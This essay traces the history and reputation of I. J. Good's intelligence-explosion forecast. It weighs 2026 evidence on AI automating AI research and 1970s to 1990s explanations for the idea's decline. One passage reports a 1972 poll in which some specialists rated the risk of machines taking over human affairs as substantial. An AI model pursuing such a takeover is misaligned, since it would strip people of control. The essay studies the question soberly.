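| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| How often Anthropic's model beat human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for its 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
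| Speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported | About four times | The staff themselves |
| Speed-up that technical workers reported | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in METR's survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that went to AI coding | Grew 100-fold in six months of 2026 | OpenAI |

The direction is clear, but the amounts are much less certain. The companies measured their own products, and Anthropic has said that it used its own models to rate the work behind the 26 per cent. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its contribution to progress, since a program may write a lot of routine code and none of the few lines that matter. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who thought the tools had made them faster, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

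Other results count against a rapid takeover of research by AI. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam went further in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, and judged the scores on OpenAI's real research tasks to be flat. His conclusion is based on one company's tests and does not rule out progress on other tasks.

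In a third reading, Noah Smith writes on his economics blog Noahpinion that superintelligence, or whatever people want to call it, is "certainly here" and that the explosion has begun, but that the world remains much the same apart from a boom in data centres. He may be applying a looser standard than Good's, which no machine is generally agreed to have met. If he is right about the rest, a machine can pass many tests of intelligence without changing ordinary life much, whereas Good expected changes in medicine every month.

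### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn these figures into a test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and asked how much each extra point must speed up AI research before the loop keeps itself going. The condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

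They set the return to research at 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on them have roughly tripled each year. For the last term they used 6.5, from Epoch AI's data on many models. With that value, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each point must add roughly 15 per cent to research productivity.

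To estimate how much each point adds, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. If the staff's fourfold speed-up is right, the gain per point is the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, or about 9 per cent. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey figures, spread over the same 16 points, give only 2 to 4 per cent. The loop would sustain itself only if the staff's speed-up over those 16 points had been nearly twelvefold.

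The result is sensitive to the first term, the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite a study of three branches of AI research that puts this return between 1.2 and 1.9. Using 1.9 instead of 1 lowers the threshold to about 8 per cent, just under the 9 per cent that follows from the staff's estimate. The loop therefore barely sustains itself with the most generous figure for each quantity, and does not sustain itself with less generous ones. However, OpenAI's 100-fold growth in computing for AI coding suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

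Cunningham and colleagues present this as a rough calculation, and they think the gain per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their result is good evidence that no such acceleration had begun by the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

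### What twenty-two authors concluded

Chan and colleagues asked instead what would happen once machines did all the research. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

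Good imagined a single machine cleverer than any engineer. The argument of Chan and colleagues requires only a machine as good as an expert, because its owner can run a great many copies. Copying also answers Bowden's objection that a machine of merely human ability would not be economical.

Chan and colleagues use the range of 1.2 to 1.9 to account for diminishing returns. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Both conditions are hard to meet. The study behind the range used historical data on human researchers, who may have found the easy improvements first, and Chan and colleagues list computing power, hard-to-automate tasks and slow training runs as possible obstacles. They write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that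 newer systems are probably approaching it. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues about the present state of the loop.

The list of authors is some evidence, because people inside the laboratories can see work that outsiders can't. But some of them have a stake in the answer, since a company is worth more to investors if its products might soon improve themselves. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, and they ask for more government control over their own employers. Simple salesmanship is therefore an unlikely explanation, though their estimates could still be wrong.

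They are also more careful than Good, writing that preliminary evidence "suggests that it could" where he wrote "unquestionably". In the Chinese technology press, 梦瑶 (2026) traced the idea to Good and 1965 in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, an article on Hinton's first paper about self-improving AI. Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to think it might happen soon (董, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*). His remark is close to saying that Good was early, but it is a report of what researchers believe, and many researchers around 1950 had been just as sure that intelligent machinery was not feasible.

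### "Super intelligence" in official language

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary that the research centre GovAI published with Chan and colleagues' paper on 28 September 2026, calls on policymakers, "including heads of government", to prepare. The proposals include auditors inside AI companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and international agreements to slow progress if necessary.

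Governments had already adopted the term "super intelligence", the successor to Good's "ultraintelligent machine", though Good had feared that his forecast would look fanciful. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Four days later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

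The titles are good evidence that the idea has regained its standing, but almost no evidence that it is true. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A government could reasonably want all of these for powerful AI that never improved itself, and officials can sign the accord without taking a view on returns to research. Officials also choose words for political effect, and China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

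## Why the idea came to seem fanciful

In 2002 the communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen wrote about the whole field in the past tense in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* Within 25 years, governments were negotiating about "super intelligence".

The BBC first broadcast the Deep Thought joke in March 1978, 22 years before Good's deadline, so his missed date cannot explain it. There are five plausible explanations for why the ultraintelligent machine came to seem fanciful, and each puts the change at a different time.

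| Explanation | When opinion should have changed |
|---|---|
| Forecast dates passed | From 1968 if other people's forecasts count, from 2000 if only Good's does |
| Funding fell and researchers avoided grand claims | In the mid-1970s, or from about 1988 |
| Home computers made the machine look ordinary | From about 1977, and mostly after 1982 |
| Science fiction writers and enthusiasts took the idea over | From the films of 1968 and 1970, or from the 1990s |
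| Specialists had never thought much of it | Not at all |

Direct evidence of how the idea's reputation changed is scarce. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations to Good's 1965 paper in each decade, or of how often the phrase "ultraintelligent machine" appeared in books and newspapers. Historians have measured the reputation of artificial intelligence as a whole, but this is a rough substitute, because a person could respect the field and still laugh at Good's machine.

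### Dates that passed before Good's

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set the earliest famous deadlines in a talk published in 1958, predicting that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music. They added that some machines could already think, learn and create, and that these would in time handle every kind of problem people had tackled. Colin Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) describes how the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert people to developments only a decade off. Good gave a similar reason in 1970 for discussing safeguards early.

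Simon went further in a 1960 forecast of his own, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. He expected machines to be able to replace people in every job in an organization in "much less than 25 years". He thought that more people would then work as wheelbarrow pushers and mahouts (elephant drivers), and fewer as scientists and executives. He meant this seriously, though it could be read as a joke.

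| Forecaster | Year | What he expected | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer as world chess champion | 1968 | No, and not until 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do every job in an organization | Well before 1985 | No |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | No |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so the 1990s | No |
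| Minsky, as Darrach quoted him | 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | No |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | No |

Minsky may not have made the 1970 forecast. Darrach quoted it in his magazine article on the Stanford robot, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Minsky's published forecast of 1967 gives the denial some support, because the quotation would mean that he had cut his estimate from a generation to eight years at most. But American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* credits him with another remark from 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which implies machines far superior to people by 1977. Minsky was probably joking, but he gave a date, so it is hard to tell how soon he expected such machines.

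Two of these deadlines, 1968 and 1978, fell in or before the year Deep Thought was first broadcast. Missed deadlines could therefore still explain the change, if they are those of Simon, Newell and Minsky. Garvey sees an effect even earlier. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Americans worried a great deal that automation would take their jobs, and the US Department of Labor listed over 800 publications on automation and similar changes from 1956 to 1963. Garvey thinks these fears were fading by the late 1960s because the promised machines had not appeared.

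The missed dates did little harm to the forecasters' careers. Simon and Newell shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, seven years after their chess deadline had passed. Critics still remembered the forecasts, however. In 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed a book about Japan's plans for intelligent computers and pointed out that the leaders of American AI had claimed to be close to the same goals 25 years before.

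Some of the jokes are too old to be a response to missed predictions. Penn State has published an account of the researcher Yood's work on the "giant brain", the popular image of the computer in the 1950s. In one cartoon from that decade, a tearful executive stands over a computer and says he feels attached to a certain button because it does the job he had when he joined the firm. In another, a boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the company now has an electronic brain for that. Yood thinks such cartoons reflected widespread insecurity. Both jokes assume the machine can do the work, and they make fun of the people it replaces.

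Bertram Raphael wrote in *The Thinking Computer* (1977), an extract from his book of the year before, that many people believed computers were inherently stupid and thought it "ridiculous" even to suggest making them smarter. He complained that the belief was so common that most people never considered how smarter computers might help them. Two cartoons and one author's impression are weak evidence for a change in public humour. But if the change was real, it happened between the 1950s and 1976, before Deep Thought and before most people had seen a home computer.

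### How reliable such forecasts are

People who laughed at Good's forecast may have had good reason if forecasts of thinking machines are usually poor. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The forecasts varied widely, and the most common estimate was 15 to 25 years ahead. Good's estimates of 20 years in the 1958 lecture and 16 years in the 1962 chapter fit this pattern, as does Simon's estimate of 20 years in 1965. A reader who noticed that forecasters kept placing the machine about 20 years away would have had reason to doubt the next forecast, whatever its argument.

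Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, explained why experts do badly at this task. Research on expert judgment suggests that people become good at forecasting when they face many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody forecasting the first thinking machine has that advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also repeated an earlier finding that experts' dates did not differ visibly from other people's.

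That result was a mistake. Katja Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a forecast, and they accepted the correction. The error does not affect the wide spread of dates or the cluster around 20 years, but the comparison cannot show that specialists knew no more than anyone else.

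The 2014 paper also examines in detail the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began. Its organizers were the leaders in their subject and planned to do the work themselves. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that, by every reasonable measure, people should have trusted the proposal more than the warnings of Dreyfus, an outsider. Yet the proposal was wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus was largely right. So people who believed the optimists in 1965 were not foolish, even though the forecasts look silly now.

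Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing a forecast by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moravec's 1978 forecast does badly on this test because it relied on regular thirty-year steps. Without the Second World War, governments might have funded computers much later, and the steps would no longer be regular. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion passes more easily because it does not depend on when anything was invented, though his dates do.

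### Who stopped making promises, and when

Garvey describes the history of AI as a series of booms that each ended when researchers failed to keep their promises. In his account, the predictions of 1958 helped persuade ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to fund AI on a large scale. When the promised machines failed to appear, ARPA cut the funding in the early 1970s, and the field lost the credibility it needed to make new promises.

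Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, remembered that contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank to almost nothing. But he also remembered that researchers had promised too much in their first proposals and felt unable to promise less in the next, "so they promised more". If he was right, researchers at first responded to disappointed sponsors by making grander claims.

Haigh disputes that there was a general decline in AI in the 1970s. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. Its membership grew by about 19 per cent a year from 1969 to 1973 and by about 23 per cent a year from 1973 to 1978, supposedly the worst years. By 1978 one in eleven of the society's members belonged to it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, according to Google's word counts.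 Its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which writers usually describe as a golden age.

Both historians may be right about different groups. Haigh says that a few famous laboratories felt the cuts most, and that people from these laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Their experience matters more to the reputation of Good's idea than the size of SIGART does, because the grandest forecasts had come from these laboratories. Haigh and Garvey also differ over why the money came. Haigh stresses personal connections, since J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and funded well-connected groups without formal competition. The office opened in 1962, four years after Simon and Newell published their predictions, so it is uncertain whether the predictions directly influenced it.

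The better-supported part of the funding explanation is that leading researchers became more careful. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of past forecasts concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier mistakes. Minsky, who had expected a solution within a generation, said in 1982 that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". This timing fits the jokes of 1978 fairly well, since comic writers had less reason to expect a serious reply when fewer specialists were saying that a thinking machine was close.

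Money and publicity returned in the 1980s, but for expert systems, programs that apply rules which engineers have collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, promoted them and warned that Japan would dominate the computer industry through its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme worth 500 million dollars. Garvey regards this warning as a threat that served the same purpose as a promise, and it helped to win American, British and European programmes of comparable or greater size. Bolter (1984) described how the promise of large profits and powerful new weapons attracted business and the military. In 1988, the year *Red Dwarf* began, Rosenberg wrote that AI had "well and truly arrived" and was a major force in universities, business and defence.

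Comic computers and a prosperous AI industry existed side by side for about ten years. An expert system that checks orders for computer parts has almost nothing to do with the ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had to believe in Good's forecast to buy one. The computer company DEC claimed that two such systems saved it more than 40 million dollars a year.

The industry collapsed at the end of the decade. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh describes a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale imagined a worst case in which the military's driverless vehicles fail, start-ups close, funding dries up, and everyone hurriedly renames their research projects. Much of this soon happened. DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, dropped its driverless vehicle at the end of 1987, and companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to look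 after them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems.

Haigh calls this the real AI winter. He reports that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling. He also notes that the Turing Award committees, which had given three of the first ten awards to AI researchers, gave none for AI work between 1995 and 2010. The book count exaggerates the decline, because researchers who kept working on neural networks called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. The awards are better evidence of what other computer scientists thought. This slump came too late to explain Deep Thought or even the first series of *Red Dwarf*, but it fits the view that the forecast seemed fanciful by the end of the century.

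### Computers at work and at home

In *The Computer Moves In*, Friedrich (1983) reported in *Time* that computers were entering offices, schools and homes "by the millions". Opinion of the ultraintelligent machine seems to have changed earlier, which suggests that home computers were not what made it look silly.

David Ahl questioned 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975 for his *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). Of the adults, 73 per cent agreed that computers were a tool just like a hammer or a lathe, and 15 per cent disagreed. Among young people and students, 61 per cent agreed. Four adults in five thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. Yet 92 per cent thought that nobody could escape the influence of computers, so people could see the computer as a tool and still think it important.

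The survey has weaknesses. Ahl edited the magazine that ran it, and a third of the respondents had training or experience with computers. He wrote that 36 per cent were young people or students, but the results in Creative Computing list 543 young people and 300 adults, which would make it 64 per cent. Somebody probably swapped the two groups. Whichever figure is right, between 65 and 69 per cent of all respondents saw the computer as an ordinary tool. More seriously, Ahl asked about computers as they were in 1975, and someone could see those as ordinary tools and still expect a thinking machine by 2000.

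A survey for the Government of Canada (1972) suggests that Canadians, like Ahl's respondents, took computers seriously but did not think of them as minds. They were less convinced that computers could form concepts or make decisions, although 70 per cent thought computers would cause unemployment or serious errors because they ignored human factors.

The historian C. Dianne Martin offers an explanation that fits these dates. She found that in the 1950s and early 1960s, much of the American public saw computers as brains that were "smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening". This image became less credible in the early 1970s, when computers entered the workplace and ordinary employees had to deal with them. Two decades later it had weakened further, and what remained was mostly fear.

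Office computers are therefore a better explanation than home computers. A clerk who has spent a morning correcting a payroll program knows how literally it follows instructions. People who used the most advanced machines could have a similar experience. In *Computers aren't so smart, after all (1974)* (2023), a blog's reprint of an old article, the writer recalls reading "portentous visions" of a cybernetic revolution and then going to MIT to play the chess program MacHack for himself. Judging by the title, he concluded that computers were not so smart.

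Familiarity with computers did not affect everyone in the same way. Sinclair sold home computers and was more certain than anybody that machines would surpass people. Dunham read Evans's book about the microprocessor and changed his career. Cheap computers may have encouraged the belief that machines were improving fast while discouraging the belief that they had minds. A survey would need separate questions to detect both effects.

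### Science fiction, enthusiasts and controversy

The idea of machines designing machines was associated with science fiction from the beginning. Good noticed in 1962 that people outside the genre seldom mentioned it. The association did not damage people who had ties to fiction, and if *2001* made thinking machines look like fantasy, that did not bother the leading computer scientists. Minsky, who had advised Kubrick on the film, received the Turing Award in 1969, the year after its release.

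The 1990s are a better fit. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, started a mailing list in 1991 that hosted hundreds of discussions about superhuman machines. lukeprog credits it with many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. Its members had agreed to keep the early messages private, so for several years specialists could not read or answer much of the most detailed discussion. The AI industry was in decline at the same time. An outsider who came across the idea then would probably have found it among enthusiasts, with few well-known researchers supporting it.

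The media scholars Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore reject the view that criticism and ridicule marked a fall for the idea of a thinking machine. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, they collected about 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and 600 from *New Scientist*, published between 1950 and 1975, and read about 100 from each magazine closely. They call the thinking machine a technological myth, meaning a story that guides what people hope for and work on. In their view, such a myth can be living or dead regardless of whether it is true.

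Natale and Ballatore found that writers kept the myth going in three ways. Writers borrowed words from other subjects, as when *New Scientist* announced in 1971 that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", meaning a sense of touch. They presented current failures as future successes. They also argued over the idea, as when the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it. Because critics were active in the early 1960s, when optimism was at its height, Natale and Ballatore conclude that criticism was part of the myth from the start and kept public attention on it.

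Natale and Ballatore's view that controversy sustains interest in the idea conflicts with Garvey's view that broken promises led to criticism and lost credibility. If Natale and Ballatore are right, interest should hold up when critics are loudest, and if Garvey is right, it should fall. Haigh's figures fit Natale and Ballatore's account for the 1970s, when SIGART and the number of mentions in books both grew in the years after Lighthill's attack. They fit Garvey's for the late 1980s, when critics such as the Dreyfus brothers were also loud, but the products had disappointed paying customers and interest collapsed. Controversy seems to have sustained the field only while somebody was willing to fund it.

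Natale and Ballatore's theory is also hard to refute, because it counts both praise and mockery as evidence that the myth is alive. *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) describes the thinking machine as a series of failures and revivals, which leaves open how long a failure would have to last before the myth was dead. Their rule that historians should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause is more useful here. People who laughed in 1978 did not know that Good would turn out to be wrong about 2000, so they had other reasons, which historians would need to explain even if the machine had arrived on time.

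### What specialists thought

The idea may never have had much standing. Lukeprog's timeline lists new arguments about the dangers of superhuman machines. Between Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's 1993 paper, its main entries name only three other non-fiction writers: Cade in 1966, Lukasiewicz in 1974 and Moravec in 1988. The list is incomplete by its own account, and it leaves out people such as Jastrow and Evans who repeated the idea without adding to the argument about danger, but three writers in 28 years is still very few.

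Specialists did take parts of the idea seriously. The Dartmouth proposal listed machines that "improve themselves" among its goals. Licklider conceded in a 1960 paper that machines alone would dominate thinking in "the distant future", as History News Network recounts, though he said this was to avoid an argument with enthusiasts. He was more interested in the long period before that, when people and computers would work together. Two years later he was in charge of ARPA's funding for computing. The field's most important sponsor therefore accepted the outcome Good forecast but saw no need to discuss it.

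In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and reported the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The median estimate for a machine with adult human intelligence was 50 years, so at least half of them expected even that to come long after Good's deadline. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

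These answers are the best evidence that specialists had not always found the idea absurd, since some of them described the risk of a takeover as substantial. But the 67 respondents worked in or near the field and were not typical of scientists in general, and Michie asked about a takeover, not about machines designing better machines. Specialists seem to have thought that intelligent machines were possible, distant and perhaps dangerous, and to have had no settled opinion about an intelligence explosion.

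Good's design fared worse than his forecast because it was based on artificial neural networks, which mainstream AI had abandoned by the late 1970s. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, all written by people with degrees from MIT or Stanford, where researchers preferred programs that followed written rules. The most widely used one, by Patrick Winston, left out neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook spent two sentences on attempts to build learning programs from random networks, dismissing them because none had "met with any degree of success". A student who learned AI from these books would have found that most of Good's 1965 paper dealt with an approach their teachers considered dead.

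This reason for doubt fits the 1970s well and is unrelated to dates or jokes. It also helps explain why Good's reputation recovered once neural networks worked.

### What survives, and how to test it

The evidence suggests that the idea came to seem fanciful because other people's predicted dates had passed, computers had become familiar in offices, and leading researchers had grown reluctant to make forecasts after about 1973. Good's own missed deadline and the arrival of home computers came too late to have started this change. The AI winter of the late 1980s then made an already unfashionable idea look much worse, and the Extropians' private discussions probably did little to help. The intelligence explosion never had much standing, but the broader idea of thinking machines had the support of some of the most honoured people in computer science.

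The relative weight of these causes is still a guess. Historians could reduce the guesswork with records that already exist.

| Records | What to look for | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Digitized newspapers and magazines, 1965 to 2000 | Every use of "ultraintelligent machine", with or without a hyphen, sorted by year into serious, joking and neutral | Serious uses that give way to jokes before 1978 would point to missed dates and office computers. Few uses in any year would point to low standing throughout |
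| Papers that cite Good's 1965 paper | The number in each decade, and whether the writer cites the machine, the theory of memory or the statistics | A peak followed by a fall would mean that the idea had standing to lose |
| Research proposals to ARPA and the British research council, 1963 to 1990 | Whether claims about human-level machines disappear, and whether they do so before or after the cuts | Claims that disappear afterwards would support the funding explanation |
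| Letters and reviews from the broadcast of Evans's series in 1979 | Whether viewers treated the ultraintelligent machine as a forecast or as entertainment | How the general public saw the idea soon after Deep Thought |
| Douglas Adams's notes and drafts | Any sign that he had read Good, Clarke or Evans | Whether the best-known joke was about Good's idea or only about computers |
| Extropian messages from before 1996 | Which academic researchers took part | Whether specialists had left the discussion to enthusiasts |

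The newspaper search would be the easiest place to start, but sorting the results is harder than it looks. At least two people should classify each passage independently, because Good's own sentences about status-acquiring boxes could easily be mistaken for jokes.
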